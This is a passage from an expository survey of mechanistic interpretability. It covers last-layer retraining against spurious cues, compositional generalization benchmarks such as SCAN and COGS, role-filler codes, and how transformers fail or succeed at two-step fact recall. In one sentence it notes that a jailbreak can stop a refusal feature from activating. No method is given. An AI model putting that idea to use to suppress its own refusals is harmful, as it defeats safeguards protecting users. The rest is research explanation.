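The last layer of such a classifier computes

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_n z_n + b

where the z's are the activations that the rest of the network supplies. The repair keeps the z's and learns new w's from a small set of examples in which the misleading cue no longer predicts the label. For Waterbirds, about 500 pictures were enough to retrain weights on 2,048 activations. The table compares accuracy on the worst group, meaning the worst combination of label and cue, with average accuracy when each group counts in proportion to its share of the training data.

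| Task | Misleading cue | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| How two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

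The averages fall because the cue helps on most of the training data. The method became popular, and *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) calls it the state of the art for improving accuracy on the worst group.

Retraining the last layer works only if the network has already learned the right features. The Waterbirds networks had been pretrained on ImageNet. Without pretraining, accuracy on the worst group was 6.9%, and retraining the last layer raised it to only 53.9%. Networks without pretraining had fewer than 5,000 pictures to learn from, so they had probably not learned to recognize the birds well.

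A network may also mix reliable and unreliable features in the same neurons. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training data had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. Maps of where neurons respond in example images suggested that some neurons responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when there was one. The last layer has one weight for each neuron, so retraining it can't keep one response and discard the other. Le and colleagues warn that such maps may be inaccurate.

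In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) later investigated the source of this improvement by separately varying the balance between common and rare groups in the original training data and in the retraining data. On the same four benchmarks, retraining brought no significant gain unless its data were better balanced than the original training data. They also found that retraining only the last layer gave about the same accuracy on the worst group as training the whole network on equally balanced data. This supports the claim that the features were already adequate, since learning new ones would have added little. But the network could not learn which features to rely on until someone supplied examples that separated the bird from the background.

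### Four ways for sound circuitry to go unused

The parentheses models and the bird classifiers both contained what they needed to answer correctly. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) call this "sound circuitry" in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. They mean features, connections and circuits that match the structure of a task well enough to give reliable answers if they are applied correctly and control the output. They distinguish four reasons why a network with sound circuitry may still fail.

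The circuitry may never activate on the input in question. Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama-3 does arithmetic with many heuristics, each active only for a limited range of numbers. An attacker can also cause this deliberately, with a jailbreak that keeps a feature that would normally lead to a refusal from activating. Multiplying an inactive component's output by 1.6 does not help, because that output is zero.

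Circuitry may also be active but misapplied. Queloz and Beckmann's example is a transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan. A map reconstructed from its routes looked nothing like the real streets, and Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model had not learned them. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the model's activations and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations at least 90% of the time. On journeys much longer than those in training, however, the signal for the taxi's position could become too weak, and the model then sometimes chose a turn that was legal at another intersection.

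In the third case, other mechanisms outweigh the sound one, as in the parentheses study. Queloz and Beckmann's other example is the syllogism. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 Medium prompts of the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". Early layers favour B, which repeats the first premise. Head 10 of layer 11 then suppresses B, and later heads carry C to the output. When words replaced the letters, the same circuit was still necessary, but heads that carry world knowledge also affected the result. Kim and colleagues call this "partial contamination", a weaker claim than saying the circuit was outweighed. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) reports that steering can make models' judgments of validity more accurate and less dependent on whether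 the content is plausible.

Finally, the network may run out of computation. In some failures of two-step recall, it computes the intermediate result too late to use in the second step. Letting the model write out its reasoning gives it more computation.

These failures can produce the same wrong answer but need different repairs. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that further training after pre-training may be enough when circuitry is dormant, misapplied or outweighed by unreliable components, and that allowing more reasoning tokens helps when the model does too little computation. If the circuitry is missing, the model needs more pre-training.

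The categories overlap in practice. The taxi model stores 4,516 intersections as overlapping directions, so the signal for one partly activates others. In 25% of its illegal moves, a wrong intersection was the most active, usually one that shared few legal turns with the true one. In another 24%, the right intersection was still the most active, but the wrong ones added enough to the scores of illegal turns to cause the error. These errors fit "drowned out" at least as well as "misapplied", and Beckmann and colleagues themselves attribute the misapplication largely to interference between intersections.

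### Too weak or too strong

It isn't obvious what to blame when unreliable components outweigh a sound one. In the invented example, let a multiply the sound head's output and b multiply the outputs of the other five. The right token wins if

2.0a > 3.0b, or a/b > 1.5

The answer depends only on the ratio of a to b, so either setting a to 1.6 or setting b to 0.6 corrects it. We therefore can't tell from the failing run whether the sound head is too weak or the others are too strong. Qwen's opposing layers posed the same problem.

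Comparing the run with a successful one can help. If the five heads add 3.0 to the wrong token on every input, and the sound head's contribution falls from 3.2 on familiar inputs to 2.0 on unfamiliar ones, the obvious cause is the change in the sound head. But both sides may have changed. Suppose the five heads together add only 1.8 on familiar inputs:

| | Other heads as on familiar input (1.8) | Other heads as on unfamiliar input (3.0) |
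|---|---|---|
| Sound head as on familiar input (3.2) | Right by 1.4 | Right by 0.2 |
| Sound head as on unfamiliar input (2.0) | Right by 0.2 | Wrong by 1.0 |

Each change reduces the correct token's lead by 1.2, whether or not the other has happened, so the interaction term for the lead is zero. But the answer becomes wrong only when both changes happen, so the effect on the answer is entirely interaction. Undoing either change would repair the failure. In such a case, the ratio is the best way to assign blame.

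The taxi model seems to fail in this way. On long journeys, the signal for its position weakens and the noise from other intersections grows. Beckmann and colleagues tested strengthening the signal and clearing the noise separately. In the 25% of illegal moves where a wrong intersection had taken over, strengthening the right signal cut the probability of an illegal move by 56%, and clearing the noise cut it by 80%. In a further 29%, where the signal was weakest, strengthening it cut the probability by 75%, and clearing the noise cut it by 63%. Which correction worked better depended on how weak the signal had become. Strengthening the signal for the correct position after every move raised the share of long test rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%.

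No such comparison is possible for GPT-2 on the four-parenthesis sub-task. None of the GPT-2 models got it right, so there is no successful run to show what the components would normally contribute.

A component can also be unreliable on its own without being faulty. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is near 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and only the combination gives 95. Scoring each component's accuracy separately could mark both pathways as unreliable, and weakening them would remove a working method. Many of the noisy components in the parentheses models may likewise help on other inputs.

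This affects whether the failure has a local cause. In the invented example, six heads account for the whole error, and as a group they could pass the size test. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening five heads was enough to correct the errors with three parentheses, but the support for the wrong token may have come from hundreds of components.

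## Networks that encode parts correctly but cannot recombine them

Strengthening a few heads could repair the parentheses models because those heads already promoted the right token. Other networks handle each part correctly in other inputs but fail when those familiar parts are arranged in new ways.

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn discussed this weakness in 1988. They pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this systematicity and explained that the mental representations of both thoughts have the same constituents, which the mind combines by the same operations. They thought a system without such structure was very unlikely to behave this way, and they challenged defenders of neural networks to show how one could. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity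 in End-to-End Models*, stress that the challenge was about representations, whereas most later tests measure only behaviour. A network can pass a behavioural test without having systematic representations, or have them and still not behave systematically.

### SCAN and COGS

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in a 13-word language, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. They trained recurrent networks that read a command word by word into a vector and then generate the actions from it.

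The best network got 99.8% of the commands right when a random fifth were held out for testing. Networks did much worse when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. Those trained on sequences of up to 22 actions got at most 20.8% of longer sequences right. Those that had seen "jump" only on its own, but "run", "walk" and "look" in all kinds of commands, got at most 1.2% of commands like "jump twice" right.

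The networks did better when "turn left" was the command they had seen only on its own, reaching 90.3% accuracy. One network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" yet failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left". All 45 commands it got wrong joined another command to "turn left" or "turn left thrice", though it could carry out both on their own.

COGS, by Kim and Linzen (2020), is closer to ordinary English. The network has to translate a sentence into a logical formula. In slightly simplified form, "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

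hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄) AND cake(x₄)

The numbers give each word's position, counting from zero. The agent is whoever eats, and the theme is what gets eaten. In training, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject, but the test includes sentences like "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object.

Kim and Linzen's three networks scored 96 to 99% on the kinds of sentences they had trained on, but averaged only 16 to 35% on new combinations. They did best when a familiar word appeared in a familiar structure where they had not seen it before. When the structure itself was new, accuracy was at or near zero. In one such test, "on the table" described a subject, though in training it had described only objects. A transformer five times as large did no better.

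These scores are now mostly of historical interest. Most of the methods in *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) reached 99% on the "jump" test in at least one run. The system in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) scores 99.59% on SCAN, although ordinary transformers trained on SCAN still fail on longer sequences and new templates. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that many nearly perfect methods need extra training data or drastic changes to the architecture, which may not work beyond these benchmarks. Some of the early failures may also have had little to do with combining meanings, since *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of the COGS notation strongly affect the scores.

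### Roles and fillers

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, present evidence that ordinary networks do have structured representations. Simply adding up the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" would not be enough, because "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum. A tensor product representation avoids this by pairing each element, or filler, with a role that gives its position:

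E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the filler's vector f by every number in the role's vector r, which gives a matrix. W and b convert the sum of these matrices into a vector in the network's coordinates.

Suppose a network represents "cats" as (1, 2), "dogs" as (3, 1), the subject role as (1, 0) and the object role as (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes a matrix with first column (1, 2) and second column (3, 1). In "dogs chase cats", the columns are swapped. Multiplying the matrix by the subject vector returns the first column, so a later layer can easily recover the subject.

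To test whether a network uses such a code, McCoy and colleagues train a second model of this form to imitate the network's vectors. They then feed the imitations to the rest of the network and check whether its answers are still right. In recurrent networks that reverse lists of letters, at least 99.98% of the answers were right when each letter's role recorded its distance from both ends of the list. Giving every letter the same role worked very badly. Roles based on the neighbouring letters also did worse than the distance-based roles, even though there were 729 of them and only 21 based on distance, so having more parameters does not explain the success.

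The method also worked on GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, in six tasks involving arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. Replacing the model's vectors for the input at every layer lowered its accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points on average. The researchers could also edit the vectors. To move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they computed

new vector = old vector − code(polite, object adjective) + code(polite, subject adjective)

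The model then generally responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%, which is good evidence that the model uses these codes.

Swapping one filler for another usually worked even when the researchers edited only the vectors at that word's position. Changing a role worked much less well unless they also edited the vectors at other positions. In GPT-OSS, a word's identity therefore seems to be stored mostly at its own position, while information about its role seems to be spread across the sentence. If so, an error about a word's role would be harder to trace to one place than an error about its identity.

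### Why a compositional code may not be enough

If a network has separate codes for "hedgehog" and "object" and a general way to combine them, it should handle "hedgehog" as an object as easily as any other noun. Networks nevertheless do badly on tests like COGS, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that this may be because a network develops compositional codes only for the combinations it has encountered.

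Their illustration is word2vec, an older system that learns one vector per word. Its vectors seemed to obey rules such as

king − man + woman ≈ queen

Later researchers questioned this result, but McCoy and colleagues assume it for the sake of argument. Word2vec is only a lookup table, so the relationships between the vectors of related words come entirely from training. If the training text had never mentioned "queen", the word's vector would never have moved to the right place, and the rule would fail for that word but still hold for others.

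McCoy and colleagues tested new combinations, but their tests leave this possibility open. For example, they removed every list with C in third place from the imitation model's training data. For almost all networks, the model could still predict the codes of such lists far better than chance. However, the networks themselves had trained on such lists. The result shows that their codes for familiar combinations follow a general formula, but they may not apply that formula to combinations they have never seen.

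Lake and Baroni's early networks give some support to the explanation. The cosine between the vectors for "run twice" and "look twice" was 0.72, but "jump twice" had a cosine of only 0.19 with its closest training command, and its neighbours looked arbitrary. The word2vec example isn't a perfect match, because "jump" was isolated even on its own, with no cosine above 0.15. The network had therefore failed to encode one of the parts as a verb like the others before combining it with anything. Training on eight combinations with "jump" raised accuracy on the rest to 38.3%, and training on 32 raised it to 88.4%.

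The failure could also arise later in the network. Vegner and colleagues point out that one module may have systematic representations that a later module fails to use. Yao and Koller concluded from probes that, on tests of this kind, the encoder, which reads the sentence, had the necessary linguistic knowledge, but the decoder, which writes the output, did not use it. But a probe may succeed by reading the information in a form that the decoder cannot use, in which case the encoder would be partly responsible for the failure.

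A third possibility is that the codes are too imprecise. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct complex sentences from the vector that a language model computes at the final full stop. It reconstructed 71% of the sentences exactly from GPT-OSS's middle-layer vectors and 96% from the idealized imitations of those vectors, even though it had trained on the real ones. GPT-OSS therefore seems to follow the role-and-filler formula only approximately, even in sentences made of common words and structures.

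One could distinguish between these explanations by computing the vector that the formula gives for "hedgehog" as an object and inserting it into a network that gets such sentences wrong. If the network then answered correctly, the encoding would be at fault; otherwise, the problem would probably be in the decoder. McCoy and colleagues' editing method seems suited to this test, but they used it on tasks that the networks already performed well.

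### Syntax that the network only partly uses

In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) examined the internals of networks that fail such tests. They trained small transformers from scratch because the text used to train large language models contains the structures that the test should withhold. One set of networks translated English into Japanese, and another parsed English into logical formulas like those in COGS.

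In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". In the tests, such phrases described indirect objects ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup"). For each test, Kumon and Yanaka also looked for a subnetwork that did better than the whole network, by training a mask that switched off some weights and left the others unchanged.

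| Task | Network | Phrase describes indirect object | Phrase describes subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Whole network | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Translation | Best subnetwork found | 91.4% | 57.0% |
| Parsing | Whole network | 55.3% | 0.1% |
| Parsing | Best subnetwork found | 91.2% | 12.4% |

Whole networks scored at least 99.8% on sentences of familiar kinds. Like the parentheses models, they contained a better solution than their answers suggested. But the mask was trained on examples of the new combinations, so it may have helped create the solution as well as find it. Kumon and Yanaka note, however, that such masks can learn little by themselves. The mask also removed about 30% to 50% of the weights in most layers, which is far too many to count as a local cause.

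To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers erased specific syntactic information from every layer. Their method changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from recovering the erased information. Erasing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced the subnetworks' accuracy to almost zero, so the subnetworks do use syntax. The researchers then erased only the information about phrases that describe indirect objects. A fully compositional solution to the indirect-object test would need this information, but the subnetworks for that test lost much less accuracy. They must have relied partly on some other method, which the translation network had learned by about the 200th of 500 passes through the training data. The part of its solution that did use syntax kept improving after that.

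The subject test came closer to revealing a specific cause. Erasing information about the boundaries of phrases that describe direct objects made the subnetworks considerably more accurate, especially in parsing. Kumon and Yanaka infer that the subnetworks had learned too strong a link between such phrases and direct objects. The information is correct and presumably useful in ordinary sentences, but it interferes when the same kind of phrase describes a subject. The profession classifier failed in a similar way, by using accurate gender features for the wrong purpose.

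Accuracy also improved when the researchers added training sentences in which a relative clause, such as one beginning with "who", describes an indirect or direct object. On the indirect-object test, it rose by about 40 percentage points in both tasks. Most of this gain disappeared when they erased the information about phrases describing indirect objects, which suggests that the extra examples had taught the networks to use the relevant syntax.

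### Right answers without compositional features

A network can also pass a test of new combinations without representing the parts separately. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) built such a case in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*. Each input consists of an instruction and an image of one coloured shape on a black canvas. The Translate task is to move the shape six pixels left or up, and the Rotate task is to turn it by 90 or 180 degrees. Two shapes, two colours and two instructions give eight combinations, and the networks trained on four of them.

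On the combination least like the training data, a transformer, two other standard networks and a network designed to recognize objects produced no correct images in either the Translate or the Rotate task. One of the researchers' own networks got every Translate image right but had no meaningful success on new combinations in Rotate.

The network's last layer shows why, because it builds the output by copying pixels from the input, so one can see where each pixel came from. The network moved whole rows and columns, including the black canvas around the shape, instead of picking out the shape and moving it. Moving black pixels onto other black pixels doesn't change the image. The shift also works the same way for every shape and colour, so the network can handle new combinations of them. The method fails for rotation, which needs a different kind of movement.

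The example is somewhat artificial because the researchers designed this layer to move only whole rows and columns. But they also built a version that could copy each pixel separately. It got about 80% of the new Translate combinations right, and it did not learn to treat the shape as a unit either. Their analysis covers only the copying layer, so earlier layers may still represent the shape. Even so, the copying pattern shows that the network, despite its perfect score, would probably fail on an image with a second shape that should stay still, because it would move both shapes.

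SCAN has a similar weakness. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) reversed the task, so that a network had to infer the command from the actions. They found that models that do well on SCAN don't necessarily do well on the reversed task. Vegner and colleagues also cite the paper's argument that simple modelling tricks can produce high SCAN scores without structured representations. A model that scores well this way may never have had a sound compositional mechanism, so if it later fails on a related task, it would be a mistake to look for one that broke down.

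### A circuit that does recombine parts

Showing that a network really combines parts requires finding the mechanism. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, found it in a transformer with two encoder layers and two decoder layers. Each problem comes with new definitions, so memorizing them doesn't help. For example, if A means red, B means blue, and "A S B" means "blue red", the network has to work out that "B S A" means "red blue". After training on 10,000 problems, the network got 98% of 2,000 new ones right.

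The circuit solves the example by matching positions:

1. In the definition of A, the symbol A attends to the A in the question "B S A" and picks up the information that it is third.
2. The word "red" attends to the A that it defines and picks up the same position, so "red" now carries the label "third in the question".
3. In the rule "A S B means blue red", the word "blue" attends to B and to S. Together they indicate that "blue" comes from the third place in "A S B".
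4. The decoder attends to the first colour in the rule, "blue", and picks up the label "third".
5. An output head looks for the colour that is labelled "third in the question", finds "red" and writes it.

The decoder then repeats the last two steps for the second colour. The positions act as roles and the colours as fillers. The output head only has to match two position labels, so it can handle a pairing of rule and colours that never occurred in training.

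Several ablations support this account. Disabling the heads that carry out the first step removed the position labels from the output of the second. Disabling the heads for the second step removed the labels from the information that the output head searches. On the rule's side of the match, two encoder heads were enough to supply the positions, and disabling either one disrupted them. When the researchers swapped the positions of A and B at the first step and held the rule's side fixed, the output head attended to "blue" instead of "red", as the account predicts.

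The swap changed where the output head attended, but the researchers did not show that it fully changed the network's answer, because other heads do similar work. They studied a very small network with six colours and nine symbols, and do not know whether larger models contain similar circuits.

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis argue that networks trained on many small problems of this kind may succeed by learning the distribution of problems, without compositional features. Tang and colleagues' results are evidence against this for their own network, which represents positions separately from colours and uses them to choose its answer. The network may still be unable to solve problems of a different form.

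The circuit also shows how a network could encode every part correctly and still fail. If the label "third" never reached the word "red", the network could still represent the colour, the symbol and the position accurately in separate places, yet give the wrong answer. Checking the features one at a time would not reveal the missing link, but testing the heads that pass on the positions could. Tang and colleagues do not explain the 2% of problems that their network got wrong. Some of these errors may come from the later words of long answers. The main output head attends to the right colour more than 90% of the time for the first three words, but it is less reliable after that, and two other heads only partly compensate.

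## Two-step recall: both facts known, the combination missed

Tang and colleagues studied a network whose prompt contained everything it had to combine. But language models often have to combine facts that they learned in training and store in their weights. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. The model should then be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in". One fact leads from A to B, another from B to C, and the model has to find C without being given B. Researchers call each fact a hop and B the bridge.

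A model that can write out its reasoning can first write "Michelle" and then answer a question about her. Without written reasoning, it has to find the intermediate answer and use it in a single pass through its layers, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it went from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Models can fail at this even when they answer both single questions correctly, which means the knowledge they need is in their weights.

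### Facts that work alone but not in combination

Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on invented facts, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Each of 2,000 entities had 20 relations to others, which made 40,000 single facts. The models trained on all of these facts, and also on two-step questions that combined only 95% of them. The other 5% appeared only as single facts, just as "jump" appeared only on its own in SCAN.

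After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered over 99% of its training questions but at most 9.2% of new questions that combined the same facts. About fifty times as much training brought that figure close to 100%. This is an example of grokking, in which a network's accuracy on new questions improves long after it has fitted its training data. But on questions that combined two facts from the remaining 5%, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

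By the end of training, the model's lower layers found the bridge and its upper layers looked up the second fact. The storage this requires helps explain both the success and the failure. The training set had 7.2 two-step examples for each of the 38,000 facts it combined. To memorize everything, the model would have to store 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-step answers, or 313,600 items. The two-stage method needs the 40,000 facts in the lower layers and a second copy, in the upper layers, of those used in the second step, which makes at most 78,000 items. Training tends to favour the solution that stores less. But a second copy of the 2,000 facts that occur only on their own never reduces the training loss, so the upper layers can't look one up when a question needs it.

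A comparison task also supports this explanation. The models correctly compared two entities, for example by age, even when the relevant facts had appeared in training only on their own. They retrieved both values in parallel in the lower layers, so they needed only one stored copy of each fact.

### The second step fails

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested the two steps separately. They trained an eight-layer transformer on the same kind of data, in which some facts were "combined" (the two-step training questions could include them) and others were "isolated" (they occurred only on their own). When both facts in a new question were combined, the model eventually answered every question correctly. When only the first was isolated, it answered more than 80% correctly. When the second was isolated, accuracy stayed near zero, whether the first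 was combined or isolated.

Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the model's progress through a question. This technique applies the unembedding to an intermediate layer to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. By layer 5, the activations at the first relation ("wife") strongly favoured the bridge ("Michelle"). After layer 5, the answer began to appear at the second relation ("born in"). The researchers therefore took the layer-5 state at the first relation as the model's representation of the bridge.

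They then used patching to test whether this representation is the same whichever fact it comes from. Suppose a question asks when Barack's wife was born. Patching replaces the layer-5 state with the state from another fact that leads to Michelle, such as who Malia's mother is. If both facts produce the same internal "Michelle", the model should still answer 1964. Early in training, such swaps usually failed. Swaps using states from combined facts began to work at about the time the model began to answer new questions about combined facts. Swaps using states from isolated facts began to work later, when the model also began to answer questions whose first fact was isolated. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model was using the state.

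The lower layers therefore produce a usable bridge even from isolated facts. Wang and colleagues had also found that layer 5 encoded the right bridge and relation for questions made of two isolated facts, so the failure must arise after layer 5.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the model trains on the fact that Michelle was born in 1964, its lower layers retrieve "1964" by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to pass it on to the output. In a two-step question, the upper layers receive "Michelle" and "born in" and have to retrieve 1964 themselves, which they never learn to do from training on the single fact.

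Two measurements support the explanation. For single facts, a linear function of the layer-5 activations predicted the final activations almost perfectly, as expected if the upper layers only convert an answer into output form. For two-step questions, the fit was much worse. The comparison is not decisive, because in two-step questions the upper layers also have to retrieve the bridge from another position, which the linear function cannot do.

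In the other, more direct measurement, the researchers blocked attention between positions in three neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention from the second relation to the bridge in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. For single facts, blocking attention from the relation to the entity had only a minor effect in those layers but a large one in the lower layers. The model therefore looks up a fact in its lower layers when asked for it directly, and in its upper layers when the fact is the second step of a question.

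### Two repairs

If the upper layers lack the isolated facts, training them on those facts should help. After ordinary training, Zhang and colleagues collected the layer-5 states for entities and relations. They fed pairs of these states, such as those for "Michelle" and "born in", into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the right answer. This extra training covered the isolated facts but included no two-step questions about them. It substantially improved accuracy on both kinds of question that had failed, and took 7,750 steps, compared with 3.5 million for the original training. Since only the upper layers were trained further, the improvement is good evidence that the bridge they received was adequate.

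A cruder version was less selective. The researchers trained the upper four layers on facts given as the token vectors that normally enter the first layer. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when a combined fact preceded an isolated one, but only to about 4% when both were isolated. When an isolated fact preceded a combined one, accuracy fell from over 80% to about 6%.

The second repair was to run the same four layers twice, which makes the model a looped transformer. The first pass finds the bridge. The second pass uses the same weights, so it has access to the same stored facts and can look up the answer. The researchers tested this on the invented facts and on facts about people from Wikidata, a public database.

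| First fact | Second fact | Standard model, invented facts | Looped model, invented facts | Looped model, Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Combined | over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Combined | Isolated | almost 0% | 97% | 79% |
| Isolated | Isolated | almost 0% | 84% | 66% |

An appendix to the paper gives lower figures for the looped model on invented facts, about 80% when only the first fact was isolated and 60% when both were. Even these lower figures are a large improvement for cases where the second fact was isolated.

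Looping also made the bridge resemble an ordinary input. The cosine similarity between the bridge's layer-5 state and the same entity's layer-1 state in a single-fact question was 0.81 in the looped model and about zero in the standard one. Written reasoning has a similar effect, because the model writes the bridge as a token and then processes it from the first layer again. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model to write out the bridge raised accuracy on questions combining two isolated facts to nearly 100%.

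### A correct bridge in the wrong form

Looping does not always work. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a looped transformer with half of all facts left isolated and only two examples of two-step recall for each combined fact. The model correctly answered 8.3% of questions that combined isolated facts.

After the first pass, this model assigned a probability of almost 1 to the correct bridge, and the weights for the second pass contained the second fact. But the bridge's state had a cosine of only 0.27 with the bridge's token vector, which is the form in which the layers receive an entity in a single-fact question. Between the two passes, Fu and colleagues therefore moved the state towards the token vector:

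new state = (1 − α) · old state + α · token vector of the most probable entity

Accuracy rose to 25.9% with α = 0.1 and was close to 100% with α at about 0.5. The researchers changed one vector at one position and did not retrain the model. This failure does trace to a feature. The bridge is present, but in a form that the next step cannot use well. Judged by outputs alone, the failure looks the same as the one in Zhang and colleagues' standard model, where the upper layers had no copy of the fact to look up.

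Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, confirmed that form matters by building looped models that feed the bridge into the second pass as a token vector. When trained only to predict answers, the best model correctly answered about 99% of questions about isolated facts. When they fed in the internal state without converting it to a token vector, accuracy was at most 3%, although the state still identified the correct bridge at least 99.9% of the time. They had predicted this result before running the test.

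Language models, however, are trained to predict every token, not just answers. With this training, the converting model's average accuracy peaked at 78% and ended at 49%. It still answered every single-fact question about the isolated facts and found the right bridge for most two-step questions. Supplying the true bridge raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, so most of the decline happened in the second step. In one version of the experiment, the decline disappeared when the researchers stopped training the model to predict the words other than the answer in the two-step sentences. They could identify where the failure arises and which training signal produces it, but not what that signal changes inside the model to damage the second step.

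### The identity bridge

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, attribute the failure to missing training examples. In the usual experiments, a model can learn that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 using unrelated features for Michelle, because nothing requires it to treat her as the same entity in both facts. Lin and colleagues added "identity bridge" examples, which map the entity linking the two facts to itself ("Michelle → Michelle"). Models trained on these and on single facts could answer two-step questions without having trained on any. When each entity had only one possible first-step relation, they answered almost every question correctly.

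They seem to have done this without taking two steps. Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which each input token contributes one row of scores:

score of c = W(subject, c) + W(first relation, c) + W(second relation, c)

The identity example and the fact about her birth give Michelle's row high scores for both "Michelle" and "1964". The fact about Barack's wife gives Barack's row a high score for "Michelle". Training favours solutions in which rows share patterns, so Barack's row also gains a higher score for "1964". The relation "born in" raises the scores of years in general, and the network gets from Barack to 1964 directly. Lin and colleagues prove that, in the simplest case with many entities, this network answers two-step questions correctly only if the training data include the identity examples.

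The formula also shows the weakness of this shortcut. The relation "wife" adds the same scores whoever the subject is, so it cannot select the right year if Barack's row favours both his wife's year of birth and his mother's. Accuracy fell as the researchers increased the number of first relations from one to nine in the simplified network, GPT-2 and three more modern designs. Smaller initial weights, or a stronger penalty on large weights, restored much of GPT-2's accuracy. They also brought its internal state for "Barack's wife" closer to its state for "Michelle", so it may have begun to use a real intermediate step.

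The shortcut may matter in large models too. After Lin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts, the models became more likely to name the right city even when the prompt left out a relation, as in asking where a novel was born instead of where its author was born. The increase was small for questions the models still got wrong.

This account is compatible with a missing lookup in the upper layers. Lin and colleagues' main experiments used no two-step training questions, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 273,600. A model can also answer correctly through a direct link from subject to answer, without looking anything up in the upper layers, so the identity bridge can raise accuracy without repairing the step that failed in the eight-layer model.

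Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, predict failures from the training data alone. If several training questions have the same answer for "Barack's wife" and "Malia's mother", a model can learn to treat the two phrases as interchangeable and use an answer it learned with one phrase for a question containing the other. They define the data's coverage as the set of questions that such swaps can reach. Their models learned a swap faster when more training questions supported it. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance throughout 50,000 passes through the data.

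Those models had never seen the missing facts in any form, so their failure is less surprising than a failure with isolated facts. But the same reasoning applies to isolated facts. If no two-step training question depends on Michelle's year of birth, swapping one description of Michelle for another will never lead to the answer. Coverage can predict which questions will fail without showing which part of the network is responsible.

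### New facts in a working circuit

A model that has learned the two-step method does not always apply it to facts it learns later. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, tested this with transformers that share weights between layers and had already learned to combine isolated facts. They fine-tuned these models on 2,000 new facts, 8,000 old ones, and two-step questions about the old ones. The models could use a new fact in the first step almost as soon as they had learned it. When the new fact was needed in the second step, the models found the right bridge but still gave the wrong answer.

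The lack of a second copy does not explain this result well, because the layers share weights. The models may have learned to retrieve the new facts only from ordinary token vectors, which would be similar to the problem Fu and colleagues found, but He and colleagues did not test this. They concluded that the models needed either much longer training or many more examples that combined the new facts.

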